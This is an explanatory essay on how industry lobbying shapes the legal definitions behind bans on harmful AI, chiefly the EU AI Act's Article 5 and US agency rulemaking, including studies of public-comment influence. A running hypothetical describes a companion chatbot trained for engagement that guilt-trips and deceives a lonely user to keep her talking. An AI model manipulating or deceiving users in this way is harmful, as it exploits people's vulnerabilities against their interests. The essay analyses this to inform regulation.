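# How industry lobbying changes the definition of prohibited AI harms

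## How rules on AI harm are made and where outsiders can change them

Most law on artificial intelligence sets conditions for a product, such as testing it, documenting it, and telling people they are dealing with a machine. A smaller body of law bans some conduct outright, such as manipulating people in ways that seriously harm them. Lawyers call such conduct a prohibited practice, and no safeguard or paperwork makes it lawful. Each ban depends on a definition of what it forbids, and companies, campaigners and governments all try to change that definition before the law passes and for years afterwards. Industry lobbying is the effort by businesses that a ban would bind.

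A few words can decide whether a ban covers a product. Since February 2025 the European Union has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre breaks the ban if it uses software to infer its own agents' emotions from their voices, and *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists almost exactly this case as an example. Using the same software on customers does not break the ban, according to *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*, a post on a Wolters Kluwer legal blog.

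*Red Lines under EU AI Act*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, describes other ways a product can avoid the ban. The ban has several conditions, and a product that fails to meet any one of them falls outside it. The ban covers only inferences from biometric data, meaning data about the body or behaviour such as a face or a voice, so it does not cover emotion read from written text. A vendor that lost its voice-monitoring business could therefore sell the same employer a tool that searches the agents' typed chats for signs of anger without breaching this particular ban. Pain and fatigue are also outside the ban because they count as physical states. Software may register that someone is shouting, so long as it does not conclude that the person is angry.

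This ban is part of Article 5 of the EU's AI Act of 2024, which lists the practices that the EU forbids. The European Commission's *AI Act* page counts nine. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025, and the ninth, on systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, has applied since 2 December 2026. A company that breaks Article 5 risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

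### The American procedure

In the United States, Congress often passes a statute that sets an aim and leaves a government agency to write the binding details, a step called rulemaking. Federal agencies issued 3,410 rules through the standard procedure in 2015, about thirty for every law Congress passed that year, according to figures collected by Yackee (2019) in *The Politics of Rulemaking in the United States*.

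The procedure dates from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, and every state now has its own version. An agency must cite a statute that gives it authority over the subject. It then publishes a draft rule with its reasons and evidence and invites written comments. Anyone may comment, including trade associations, rival firms and individuals. The comments normally go into a public docket, where researchers can later compare them with the final rule. The agency must consider the comments before it issues the final rule, which binds people much as a statute does, but it does not have to change the draft in response. Yackee describes this as a right to participate in rulemaking but not to influence it.

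The comment period is the most visible opening for outsiders, but probably not the best one. They can also lobby Congress over the statute, including how much it leaves to the agency. They can talk to agency staff before a draft exists, which matters more than it used to because, Yackee writes, drafts were once short and vague but now often arrive as fully formed policy documents. Interest groups also lobby the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), which reviews significant rules, usually before the agency publishes the draft and again before the final version. In one dataset that Yackee cites, OIRA sent drafts back with suggested changes about three quarters of the time.

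Once a rule is final, a business or campaign group that it harms can sue, and a judge can strike it down if the agency went beyond its statute, skipped a required step or failed to properly consider a serious objection. Agencies take their duty to consider comments seriously largely because they could lose in court on that last ground. Outsiders can also sue to change who controls rulemaking. In late 2017 a conservative legal group in Wisconsin asked the state's supreme court to hold that the education department could not issue rules without the governor's permission. The suit did not challenge the wording of any particular rule, but sought to give the governor a say over all of the department's rules.

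Agencies can also skip most of this process by issuing guidance, which explains how they interpret a rule or statute. Political scientists know much less about who shapes guidance.

### The European procedure

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes EU laws and normally consults outsiders first. The Digital Omnibus on AI, the 2026 law that added the ninth ban, went through every stage after the proposal in under a year, which makes it a convenient example.

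In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), lawmakers wrote that consultations had revealed a need for further measures to make compliance easier. The original AI Act obliged companies to ensure that their staff had a sufficient understanding of AI. Citing experience that stakeholders had shared, the lawmakers reduced this to a duty to take measures that support such understanding. Legislators rarely credit outsiders for a softer obligation in the law itself. However, the preamble does not identify the stakeholders, and officials can cite a consultation to support a choice they had already made.

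The Commission then presents a proposal, as it did for the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Proposals tend to leak, which lets well-connected groups see them a few days early. The press had a draft of the Digital Fairness Act, a law on manipulative online design, two days before the Commission proposed it on 11 November 2026 (European Commission, *Digital Fairness Act*, 2026; Euronews, *EU to blacklist ten manipulative online design 'traps', leaked draft shows*, 2026).

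The proposal then goes to the directly elected European Parliament and the Council, where the national governments sit. Each can rewrite it, so a firm that gets nowhere with Parliament's committees may do better with a friendly ministry in its home country. Inside Parliament, one member, the rapporteur, steers each bill, and that person's priorities matter a good deal. The Irish member Michael McNamara was rapporteur for the Omnibus and led the push for the ninth ban, as reported in Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push*.

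Parliament and Council rarely want the same text, so negotiators from both meet with the Commission to agree on one. These talks, called trilogues, are held in private. Negotiators often settle the exact words of a ban at this stage, but outsiders have no docket or comment period and can rely only on their contacts in the talks. Negotiators on the Omnibus reached a provisional deal around 7 May 2026, according to the compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* (2026), and the law entered into force on 27 July.

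Adopting a ban fixes its wording but leaves a fair amount of its meaning open. The AI Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on how the Article 5 bans work in practice. The Commission approved the content of the first set, *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), on 4 February 2025, two days after the bans began to apply. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority to interpret the Act. But companies' lawyers will read the guidelines long before a case reaches the Court.

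The Commission's guidelines can narrow a ban in some respects and widen it in others. The Act's ban on emotion recognition exempts only medical and safety uses, but the guidelines also seem to accept its use for staff training, provided that personnel departments never see the results and the results don't affect promotion or the working relationship. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025), on the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, points out that this exemption appears nowhere in the Act or its preamble. If this reading holds, a call centre may use the software on its agents as long as it describes the purpose as coaching and keeps to those limits. The guidelines also broaden the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that they count hiring as part of the workplace and add training institutions, which neither the ban itself nor the related parts of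 the preamble mention. Outsiders can comment on draft guidelines for the ninth ban until 8 January 2027, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

The last stage at which outsiders can influence the rules is enforcement. National authorities have been able to enforce Article 5 since 2 August 2025, in a system that the introduction to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* series describes as highly fragmented. Each authority has to interpret the bans itself, at least until a court does. In October 2024, before the bans applied, the Dutch data protection authority published questions about the emotion-recognition ban and asked for views. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2024), an American campaign group, replied. The Dutch authority and the Bundesnetzagentur both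 read the ban as covering the detection of intentions as well as emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum doubts that the text supports this, since Article 5 mentions only emotions. Software that predicts from an employee's face in meetings that she is about to resign could be legal or illegal, depending on which reading is right.

### Lobbying, influence and capture

Lobbying is any attempt by an organised interest to change the content of a rule or law, in public or in private. It includes filing a comment in a docket and talking privately with a negotiator. EPIC's letter to the Dutch authority was also lobbying.

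Lobbying has influence when the final text differs from what it would have been without the lobbying. Nobody can observe that alternative text, so researchers often measure preference attainment, which is how close the final text comes to what a group asked for. A group can score well on this measure without having influenced the text. Suppose, as an invented case, that a seller of call-coaching software had asked the Commission for the staff-training exemption. Its preference attainment would be perfect, but it might have had no influence. Officials could have settled on the exemption months earlier for their own reasons, or a national government could have done the real pushing. The firm might also have guessed where the draft was heading and asked only for what it expected to get. The measure can also understate influence, because a firm that demands twice what it wants and receives half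 gets what it wanted but scores poorly.

Regulatory capture is a more serious charge than influence, because whoever alleges it must also show that the public was worse off. It means that an industry's own efforts have directed regulation away from the public interest and towards the industry's interest. *The Complexity of Regulatory Capture* (Shapiro, 2012) warns that people use the word both for who has power over an agency and for whether the agency failed the public. It quotes Lawrence Baxter's definition, under which capture occurs when one part of an industry gains persistent influence out of proportion to the balance of interests that the system's founders had in mind. Baxter adds that a policy is not wrong just because a powerful group supports it. For example, a carmaker that warned lawmakers that a loosely worded ban on emotion recognition would outlaw alarms for drowsy drivers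 would be lobbying for a narrower ban, and it would have a good case.

Shapiro accepts this but still thinks the burden of proof should shift at some point. He argues that most regulatory statutes aim for as much protection as is reasonable, while industry can be relied on to want less. If an agency repeatedly sides with industry, he says, observers should presume capture and leave the agency to defend its choices. This test makes sense for an agency with a protective mandate and a long record of decisions. It is harder to apply to AI bans, which are few and recent. The AI Act also aims both to promote the uptake of AI and to protect people from it, so a decision that pleases industry may be faithful to the law. Shapiro himself treats double mandates as a route to capture. The US agency that oversaw offshore oil drilling before the 2010 Deepwater Horizon disaster had to both promote drilling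 and keep it safe, and he thinks promoting it weakened the agency's work on safety.

Most AI prohibitions so far, including Article 5 and the American state laws on AI harm, come from legislatures, and relatively few come from agency rulemaking. Much of the best research on business influence concerns US federal agencies, whose dockets let researchers compare requests with results, so its findings apply only partly to these bans. An agency works within a statute and can lose in court for ignoring an objection, whereas a legislature doesn't have to answer commenters and can add a condition to a ban in the last week of negotiations. Legislators also need support at the next election, and the standard economic account of capture starts from the idea that well-organised businesses are better placed than scattered citizens to provide it. European guidelines are closer to American agency rulemaking,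 since officials publish a draft and take comments from anyone, but they interpret a ban whose words are already law. If lobbying has narrowed those words, an agency or regulator that applies them faithfully can look captured when it is only carrying out a defective mandate, as Shapiro observes of industry-friendly statutes generally.

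## The parts of a prohibition that can be narrowed or widened

The EU's bans on manipulative AI and emotion recognition each apply only to products that meet every one of their conditions, which lawyers call elements. Changing an element narrows the ban if fewer real cases then fall under it, and widens the ban if more do. Requiring every element gives those who want a narrower ban an advantage over campaigners, because a company can keep its product outside the ban by winning the argument over just one.

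In Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, point (a) of Article 5 forbids AI systems that use subliminal, "purposefully manipulative" or deceptive techniques. The system's objective or effect must be to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. This must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Point (b) forbids systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It keeps the conditions about distorted behaviour and significant harm, but does not require a particular technique or an impaired ability to make an informed decision.

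Lawyers disagree on how many elements these prohibitions have. Leiser (2024), in *Psychological Patterns and Article 5 of the AI Act*, counts six in point (a) and four in point (b). The Commission's guidelines list four for point (a), but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that they also require a plausible causal link, which the Forum would count as a fifth.

To see what each element of a prohibition does, suppose a company sells a companion chatbot, an app that acts as a friend, and trains it to keep conversations going as long as possible. Ana, who is 34 and has just moved to a city where she knows nobody, talks to it every evening. When she types that she is going to bed, it replies that it will be sitting there alone all night and asks whether she is bored of it. She usually stays another hour. Nobody at the company told the chatbot to make users feel guilty, but training rewarded replies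 that kept people talking.

### Technique and intent

"Subliminal" is the narrowest of the three kinds of technique. In psychology it usually describes a stimulus that people do not know they have perceived. *What Is a Subliminal Technique?* (Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues, 2023) mentions an example from the Commission's early briefings, an inaudible sound in a truck driver's cab that keeps him driving for longer than is safe. Real cases would be rare, because the effects of such stimuli, if they exist at all, are weak and tend to vanish within a tenth of a second. Bermúdez and colleagues therefore propose a wider definition, which covers influence when people are likely to remain unaware of the attempt, how it works, or its effect on their decisions, values or beliefs. Huawei funded this work, so industry funding does not always lead to a narrower definition, although the researchers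 also set out to spare companies excessive burdens.

*Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2023) raised another problem with the laboratory meaning when discussing the first draft of the ban. The threshold of conscious perception differs between people and shifts in the same person with hunger or tiredness, so a court would have to decide whose threshold counts. If it chose the average person's, people with weaker perception would get less protection.

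The final ban also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, but the Act defines neither term. In *Regulating AI*, Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann (2024) propose that manipulation distorts the form of a person's judgement (how she weighs things up), while deception distorts its content by supplying false information. In both cases, the outcome may not be in her best interests. Ana's chatbot does both. It makes her feel guilty, which changes how she weighs an hour's sleep, and it falsely claims that it will sit there alone, though the software does nothing between messages.

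Ana can see that the chatbot is making her feel guilty. A lobbyist could narrow the technique element by adding that the manipulation must be hidden, and many academic definitions would support this. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) warn against tying manipulation too closely to concealment, and they give guilt trips as an example of manipulation that the victim may notice. EU lawmakers took the same view in *Recital 29*, the paragraph of the Act's preamble that explains both bans. It includes techniques that people are aware of but cannot control or resist. Recitals are not binding, though judges can use them to interpret an unclear provision, so moving those words into Article 5 would make the wider reading more secure.

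The company's best defence is probably that it did not manipulate Ana "purposefully", because it wanted long conversations and the guilt was a by-product. Zhong and colleagues anticipate this defence and would replace the word so that the ban covers any system that "invokes" manipulative techniques, whether or not a developer meant it to. Franklin and colleagues keep the word but judge purpose by the system's behaviour. Under a test they borrow from earlier work on intent in algorithms, a system aims at an outcome if it had other actions available, can recognise when the outcome happens, predicts that its action will bring the outcome about, and benefits from it. The chatbot could have replied "good night". It had a signal for whether Ana stayed, its training had linked guilt to staying, and it was rewarded when she stayed. It therefore meets the test for purposeful manipulation, even if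 no engineer intended to manipulate her.

The Act does not require bad intent for the later steps of the prohibition, distorted behaviour and harm. Distorted behaviour counts whether it is the system's objective or only its effect, and under recital 29 the harm need not be intended. Lawmakers could reverse much of this by changing the "or" between objective and effect to "and". A regulator would then have to prove what the company was aiming for as well as what happened, which in practice would mean finding internal evidence such as emails.

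### Distorted behaviour and impaired decisions

Ana's behaviour is easy to measure because the company's logs record when she said good night and when she left. A narrower ban might count only economic behaviour, as the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices does. Such a ban would still take her monthly subscription into account, but not her lost evenings.

Franklin and colleagues want to widen this element to include preferences, meaning what people like and dislike. They argue that a system can change what somebody wants now and affect what she does only much later, when nobody will connect the two. Systems that learn preferences also change them, because each time a system adapts to a user, it affects what the user does next. After a year, Ana may prefer the chatbot to people without ever having spent an evening doing something she didn't want to do. The proposal would cover this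 case. It would also make the definition of "manipulate" more important, since nearly all advertising tries to change preferences.

Point (a) also requires that the system impair Ana's ability to make an informed decision. Franklin and colleagues define an informed decision as one in which the person fully understands the relevant information, the possible outcomes and the alternatives, is free of distorting influence, and understands how the AI system affects the choice. Leiser suggests something similar. Few people meet that standard when they sign a phone contract, so regulators could find an impairment almost anywhere and would have to rely mostly on the word "appreciably" to separate serious cases from trivial ones. Replacing it with "seriously" would narrow the ban without changing the definition of an informed decision.

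Another condition of the ban is that Ana would have decided differently without the manipulation. This is usually hard to prove because most manipulation leaves no record of what the person had intended to do, but Ana had just typed that she was going to bed. Someone who buys a more expensive insurance policy after a chatbot has exploited his fears may not know what he would otherwise have bought. Deleting this condition would widen the ban considerably, and point (b) already omits it.

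### Harm and its cause

The first draft of the ban covered only physical or psychological harm. In the final text, lawmakers included any kind of harm but required it to be significant. Recital 29 mentions "sufficiently important adverse impacts" on health or financial interests, and it includes harm that builds up over time. Including cumulative harm matters for Ana because an hour's lost sleep is not significant harm, but a year of short nights, dwindling friendships and subscription fees may be. Requiring the harm to follow from a single interaction would exempt the company and most companion apps.

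Removing the harm requirement would widen a prohibition the most. Lawmakers did this in 2026 for the newest ban, on intimate images made without consent, so a regulator need not show that the person in the picture suffered. Cohen points out that a harm test for manipulation leaves out damage to society. A campaign that manipulates millions of voters may undermine an election without making any of them ill or poorer. The final text includes harm to groups of people, but not to democratic institutions.

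A regulator can act before anyone gets hurt, since harm need only be "reasonably likely". Removing those words would narrow the ban to harm that has already happened. Leiser proposes widening the ban by having courts accept a system's potential to cause harm, which almost any persuasive product has. The same proposal would narrow the ban elsewhere, perhaps by accident. It refers to influence at a subconscious level and returns to physical or psychological harm. Its version of point (b) covers only systems purposefully designed to exploit people, so it might well not cover Ana's chatbot.

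Causation remains the hardest thing to prove. Cohen expects it to be a significant hurdle because nobody can fully explain how a deep learning system reached its output. The company would also argue that Ana was lonely before she installed the app. Recital 29 gives this argument some support, because intent to distort behaviour may not be assumed when the distortion comes from outside factors that the company could not control or reasonably foresee. But a company that offers a companion app can easily foresee that some of its users will be lonely.

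### Whom the ban protects and binds, and what it exempts

Point (a) protects everyone, while point (b) protects only people whose vulnerability comes from one of the listed sources. Ana is neither old nor disabled nor poor, so her best argument is that having no friends in a new city is a "specific social or economic situation". She might lose, because the examples in recital 29 are people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities. If point (b) were limited to children, she would certainly lose.

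Cohen objects in principle to lists of vulnerable groups, because machine learning can find a particular person's weak point at a particular moment, including for people no list would mention. In a pitch leaked in 2017, Facebook's Australian arm advertised that it could infer when young users felt stressed or useless, although the company denied targeting them on that basis. Franklin and colleagues would add "psychological traits", meaning fairly stable characteristics, such as suggestibility, that someone measures or infers from data. This would help people who are always easy to manipulate, but it would do less for Ana, who is vulnerable because she has just moved.

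Zhong and colleagues make a more radical proposal for point (b). They would ban any system designed for a vulnerable group but not tailored to that group's needs, such as a social-skills chatbot for autistic people that has learned from ordinary adult conversation and so uses jokes and metaphors that its users may take literally and act on. The ban would then cover carelessness as well as exploitation. It might also discourage companies from making anything for autistic people, and a duty to test such products properly might protect autistic people better than a ban.

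Both bans apply to providers, who develop a system or have it developed and market it under their own name, and to deployers, who use one professionally. A private individual who uses AI to manipulate his former wife is not a deployer, so he falls outside Article 5, even if he breaks other laws. The bans apply to AI systems, so if Ana's app runs on a model rented from a large laboratory, the app company is the provider, and the laboratory is not responsible under this ban merely for supplying the model. Extending the ban to model suppliers would widen it. Covering only systems whose "intended purpose" is manipulation would narrow it less obviously, because the Act defines that term by what the provider writes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, and no company would state that purpose there.

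Military and national security systems are exempt from the whole Act, as are systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Open-source systems are exempt from much of it but not from Article 5. An exemption there would let anyone publish a manipulative system as long as it was free and open source. Recital 29 contains softer exemptions for medical treatment that follows the law and medical standards, and for common and legitimate commercial practices. An earlier version had an exemption for therapeutic uses in the ban itself. Franklin and colleagues accepted the reason for it but feared that companies would qualify simply by mentioning therapy in their terms of service. Ana's app could have avoided the ban by calling itself a "wellness companion", which would not be enough under the final wording.

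### What one more condition costs

A ban can exclude most harmful cases even when each of its conditions looks lenient. Suppose that in 1,000 cases an AI system manipulated somebody and harm followed, and that a ban has five elements, each met by 80% of the cases. If the elements are independent, meaning that meeting one makes a case no more or less likely to meet another, 800 cases meet the first, 640 meet the first two, and 328, about a third, meet all five. If the ban also requires proof that the company intended to manipulate people, and a quarter of the cases independently meet that sixth element, the ban covers 82.

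In this model, halving the share of cases that meet any one element of a ban halves what the ban covers, so a little-noticed change to "appreciably" can narrow the ban as much as a publicly contested change to "harm". Lawmakers hollow out a ban when they keep narrowing it until it remains in force but covers few or no real cases.

In practice, the elements of a prohibition are correlated, so the actual loss of coverage would differ. A system that badly impairs people's decisions is also more likely to harm them, so the same cases will tend to pass several tests. If the same 800 cases passed all five, the ban would cover 800 instead of 328. The loss can also be greater, because slow manipulation may do the most damage over the years and yet be the hardest to trace to any single decision. If each test excluded a different 200 cases, the ban would cover nothing. With the intent test, the ban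 could cover at most 250 cases, whatever the overlap.

### The case for narrow wording

There are good reasons to define a prohibition carefully, though campaigners sometimes treat every narrowing as a loss. A company unsure whether it meets an ordinary safety rule can do more testing, but one unsure whether a ban applies has to drop the product or risk the Act's heaviest fines. Cohen thinks the original ban missed most of the problem, but warns that a badly drafted one would lead companies to abandon useful products that lawmakers never meant to forbid. Small firms would be the most likely to do so because they cannot absorb a large penalty. Similarly, Bermúdez and colleagues note that a definition broad enough to cover every troubling kind of influence would also cover the harmless kinds.

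Lawful persuasion can look very much like manipulation. An app for people who want to quit smoking might work out from a user's location and habits that he is about to buy cigarettes, and send him a message about his daughter's wedding. The message makes him feel guilty at his weakest moment, a technique that is hard to distinguish from what the chatbot does to Ana. But he installed the app for this purpose, and it does him good. The tests for harm and impaired decisions keep his app legal, so removing them to cover Ana's chatbot could ban his app too.

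Cohen would exempt systems that help people reach a goal they have chosen, provided that those people know about the techniques and agree to them. The ban would cover AI intended to change a person's behaviour by using weaknesses inferred from data about that person. It would not cover general tricks that work on everybody, because no shop or website can present choices completely neutrally. This distinction is sensible, but it would allow Ana's chatbot to send every user who tries to leave the same message designed to make them feel guilty.

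Free speech is another reason to word a ban on manipulation carefully, since a chatbot manipulates people mostly with words. Charities, preachers and political parties all try to make people feel guilty, and many of them will use AI to do it. When European Union lawmakers added the ban on intimate images, they acknowledged that it interfered with freedom of expression and the freedom to run a business. They defended it as "closely tailored" because it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people who have not consented, and because companies whose systems are not meant for such images need only take reasonable precautions. A loose ban on manipulation would be harder to defend in court on those grounds.

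That ban also shows that precise wording doesn't require more conditions. It has detailed limits but no harm test, and a company can check in advance whether a picture shows a real person's intimate parts. "Significant harm", "appreciably" and "purposefully" each narrow the manipulation ban without making it much clearer. When a trade association asks for another condition in the name of legal certainty, it is fair to ask whether the new words would help an honest company tell whether its product is legal.

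Precise rules are also easier to enforce. A regulator would struggle to prove what Ana would have done without the chatbot, or what the company intended. A rule that companion apps must not appeal to guilt when a user tries to leave would be easy to enforce, because an inspector could open a hundred test accounts, say good night on each and read the replies. But the company could retrain the chatbot to say that it has just thought of something wonderful to tell Ana, and she would still be awake at two in the morning.

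## What studies of US public comments show about business influence

Since the 1990s, researchers have used the public dockets of US agencies to check whether companies got the rule changes they asked for, such as an added condition. Their findings conflict, partly because they measure influence in different ways.

### How researchers measure a comment's influence

Suppose an agency proposes to ban companion apps from using manipulative techniques to keep people talking. A company comments that the rule should cover only apps that do this "knowingly", and the final rule contains that word.

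Researchers who code requests by hand would read the comment, note what the company wanted and record that it succeeded. This method comes closest to measuring what most people mean by winning. But it is slow, so hand-coded studies cover few rules, and coders often have to reduce a forty-page comment to whether the company wanted more or less regulation. The method also records only whether the company got what it wanted (preference attainment), not whether the comment caused the result. The agency's own lawyers may have wanted "knowingly" before the company asked for it.

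Other researchers use software to find wording shared by a comment and the final rule. It can process thousands of rules and detect phrases that a reader would miss. But it would give little weight to a single word, and a campaign group's comment saying "do not add 'knowingly'" would match the final rule as well as one from the company that asked for the word. It also misses deletions, because a clause that an agency cuts at a company's request does not appear in the final rule.

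Researchers can also ask officials what influences them. According to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), Topazian, McGinty and Hearne (2024) surveyed 115 former Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulators, who valued comments containing data and technical recommendations. Officials know things that dockets don't record, such as who phoned them, but few would admit in a survey that they gave in to pressure.

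Comparing the parts of a rule that drew comments with the parts that didn't gets somewhat closer to measuring influence than any of these methods, because the agency, the politics and the deadline are the same for both.

### The early disagreement

Golden (1998) examined comments on eleven proposed rules at three agencies. Nixon, Howard and DeWitt (2002) studied comments to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. According to Tran and colleagues, both studies found little evidence that commenting gave industry disproportionate influence. But a sample of eleven rules is too small to detect anything except a very large advantage, so Golden's result was weak evidence that business had none.

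In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee analysed almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules while other commenters did not. Business had more influence on rules where it made up a larger share of commenters.

This is still the best-known result in the field, and I think there are two main reasons for caution.

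These rules drew only about fifty comments each on average, so businesses may have won because hardly anyone else was paying attention. Firms may also comment most heavily where they already expect the agency to give way, which would produce the same pattern without any influence. Studies that count changes also understate the influence of a draft's supporters. If a draft is stricter than industry wants, industry asks for changes while campaigners ask the agency to leave it alone, and the parts that survive are not counted as successes for the campaigners.

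*The Administrative Conference and Empirical Research* (Pierce, 2015) reviews a study by Wagner and colleagues of ninety EPA rules on toxic air emissions. Regulated firms and their representatives submitted on average 81% of the detailed comments on these rules. People who wanted stricter rules submitted about 4% of all comments, and none on most of the rules. Of the changes the EPA made in response to comments, 83% weakened the rule.

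Pierce treats these figures as evidence of a strong bias towards regulated firms, but they do not show that the EPA preferred a firm's comment to an equally detailed one from an environmental group. At least part of the bias comes from who comments. Almost everyone who wrote in detail wanted weaker rules, so an agency that accepted the same fraction of every request would also have weakened most of its rules.

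Pierce explains the imbalance with a hypothetical rule that would bring $3 billion in benefits to 300 million people and cost ten firms a total of $1 billion. Each person gains $10, so nobody has a reason to spend a weekend studying the draft. Each firm stands to lose $100 million and can sensibly spend $10 million on lawyers and consultants. A ban on manipulative chatbots is similar, since each user loses some evenings to the chatbot, while the ban may take away a company's main product.

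Courts add to the imbalance. Commenters can threaten to sue over an unanswered objection, which gives them a reason to submit long comments full of data. Firms that bear a rule's costs can always sue over it, whereas people who would have benefited from a rule often cannot sue when the agency decides not to issue it. Pierce thinks private meetings before the draft matter even more than the comments.

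### When an agency cites a comment and changes nothing

Agencies publish a discussion of the comments with each final rule, but a comment cited there did not necessarily influence the rule. Love (2026), in *Hearing, Not Heeding*, tested whether citations show influence by tracking changes to the binding text of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. Tran and colleagues and Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, both found that about two thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups.

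Love argues that agencies cite comments to build a record that will stand up in court, while keeping control of the policy. This fits the law, because about a decade ago the Supreme Court described answering comments as a procedural duty in its own right (Levin 2025). An agency that expects a trade association to sue will answer the association's comment at length, even if the agency disagrees with it.

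Studies that count citations therefore probably overstate business influence. But Love's figure does not show that business usually loses, because a commenter who wanted the agency to keep its draft succeeds when nothing changes, and an agency may adopt a suggestion without crediting anyone.

### Matching comments to rules with language models

Language models let researchers compare far more text than human coders could read. The largest attempt so far, *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026), uses a dataset of 42.3 million comments and 22,400 final rules from 44 federal agencies between 2016 and 2026. Language models split the rules into provisions (single requirements, permissions, prohibitions, conditions or exceptions) and the comments into separate claims, then matched the claims to the provisions they concerned.

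The evidence on influence covers far fewer comments than the headline total. About 30.6 million of the comments went to the Federal Communications Commission, most of them in a 2017 dispute over net neutrality, and Spangher and colleagues have not yet run their matching on that collection. To measure how often agencies used commenters' wording, they sampled 1,000 matched pairs of a comment and a final provision. A language model, gpt-5-mini, sorted the pairs into four groups: the agency took wording directly from the comment, met its concern in other words, only covered the same topic, or rejected the suggestion.

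Among 800 pairs involving provisions that the agency had modified since the draft, the model found wording taken directly from the comment in 10.8% and a response in the agency's own words in another 11.8%. Among 200 pairs involving provisions added since the draft, the figures were 26% and 32%. Added provisions have no earlier version, so it makes sense that more of their wording would match a comment.

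Spangher and colleagues' 11–26% range is the share of comment–provision pairs that show direct use of the commenter's wording. They describe it too loosely as how often agencies adopt commenters' wording when rewriting provisions. If twenty people comment on a provision and the agency copies a phrase from one of them, only 5% of the pairs show direct use, even though the provision contains a commenter's words.

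In a blind check of 70 cases, a human reader agreed with 80% of the model's direct-use labels. The reader also found shared language in most of the cases that the model had put in other groups, so the model may be missing some borrowing as well as finding some where there was none.

The model's label can be correct even when the commenter didn't get what they asked for. In one of the strongest examples, the Federal Aviation Administration proposed a restricted area for aircraft. A commenter argued that the area would be active on fewer than 36 days a year, so a temporary restriction would be more suitable. The final rule kept the restricted area but used the commenter's number as a limit, allowing activation on no more than 36 days a year. The model's labels also can't establish who had an idea first.

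The largest gap in the evidence on business influence is that the uptake figures pool all commenters, so they cannot show whether an agency is more likely to borrow a sentence from a company than from a union. Spangher and colleagues did compare the arguments made by different groups of commenters, such as industry, labour unions, advocacy groups and individuals.

Fan and Yao studied 70,075 comments on 36 EPA rulemakings between 2010 and 2022. They extracted 12,243 separate obligations from the draft rules and traced each one to the final rule. Commenters had addressed only 684 of them, or 5.6%. The EPA revised 69% of the obligations that five or more commenters addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. Most of its revisions were to obligations that no commenter had addressed.

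When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rulemaking, the advantage of the heavily discussed ones shrank and was no longer statistically clear. The estimate is consistent with no effect or a fairly large one. The EPA revised obligations that drew opposition about as often as those that drew support, so the direction of the comments did not clearly matter either. Fan and Yao suggest that White House review, technical reconsideration, deadlines and the threat of lawsuits may account for most revisions.

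This is a useful corrective to studies that count any change as a response to comments, but it is less informative about business influence. Over half of all EPA comments in the collection consist only of an attachment, which is how many organisations submit their arguments, and Fan and Yao recovered only a sample of these. They also had to guess from a comment's title whether it came from an organisation or an individual, and the organisation category would include both oil companies and environmental groups.

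Fan and Yao's most important finding may be that software comparing the similarity of two texts can mistake changes of substance for light edits. Of 116 heavily discussed obligations, the software classed 58 as light edits. Fan and Yao then read the texts and asked whether a regulated company would have to behave differently. Only 15 still counted as light edits, because a few altered words had often changed what the rule required.

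### Does industry win by supplying information?

One explanation of business influence is information capture, the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's term for well-resourced participants submitting so much technical material that they gain an advantage over everyone else, including the agency. This seems likely to happen with AI, because the companies know more about their systems than anyone outside does.

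Tran and colleagues tested part of this idea on 40 federal dockets about AI from ten agencies, including requests for information as well as proposed rules. They removed very short comments, duplicates and mass campaigns, which left 2,664 comments, and used a language model to extract the sources each one cited.

In comments of equal length, businesses cited fewer sources than every other group except individuals, who cited the fewest. Universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society organisations 2.3 times, governments 2.2 times and trade associations 1.7 times. The gap was largest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses. Companies were not unusually likely to cite their own work. More than half of all self-citations came from 38 commenters, including universities and civil society groups.

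These results count against the idea that companies use public comments to overwhelm AI regulators with research. Tran and colleagues conclude only that comments alone are probably not how companies capture regulators, and even that needs some qualification.

Wagner's argument is partly about volume, and comparing comments at equal length removes that factor. Businesses were the largest group of commenters in the collection. Tran and colleagues also excluded supplementary attachments, so a technical report that a company appended to its comment would not count. Companies may also have no source to cite for the information that gives them the most power. If a chatbot company writes that a ban on guilt-inducing messages would require it to retrain its model at great expense, the agency has no published source to check the claim against.

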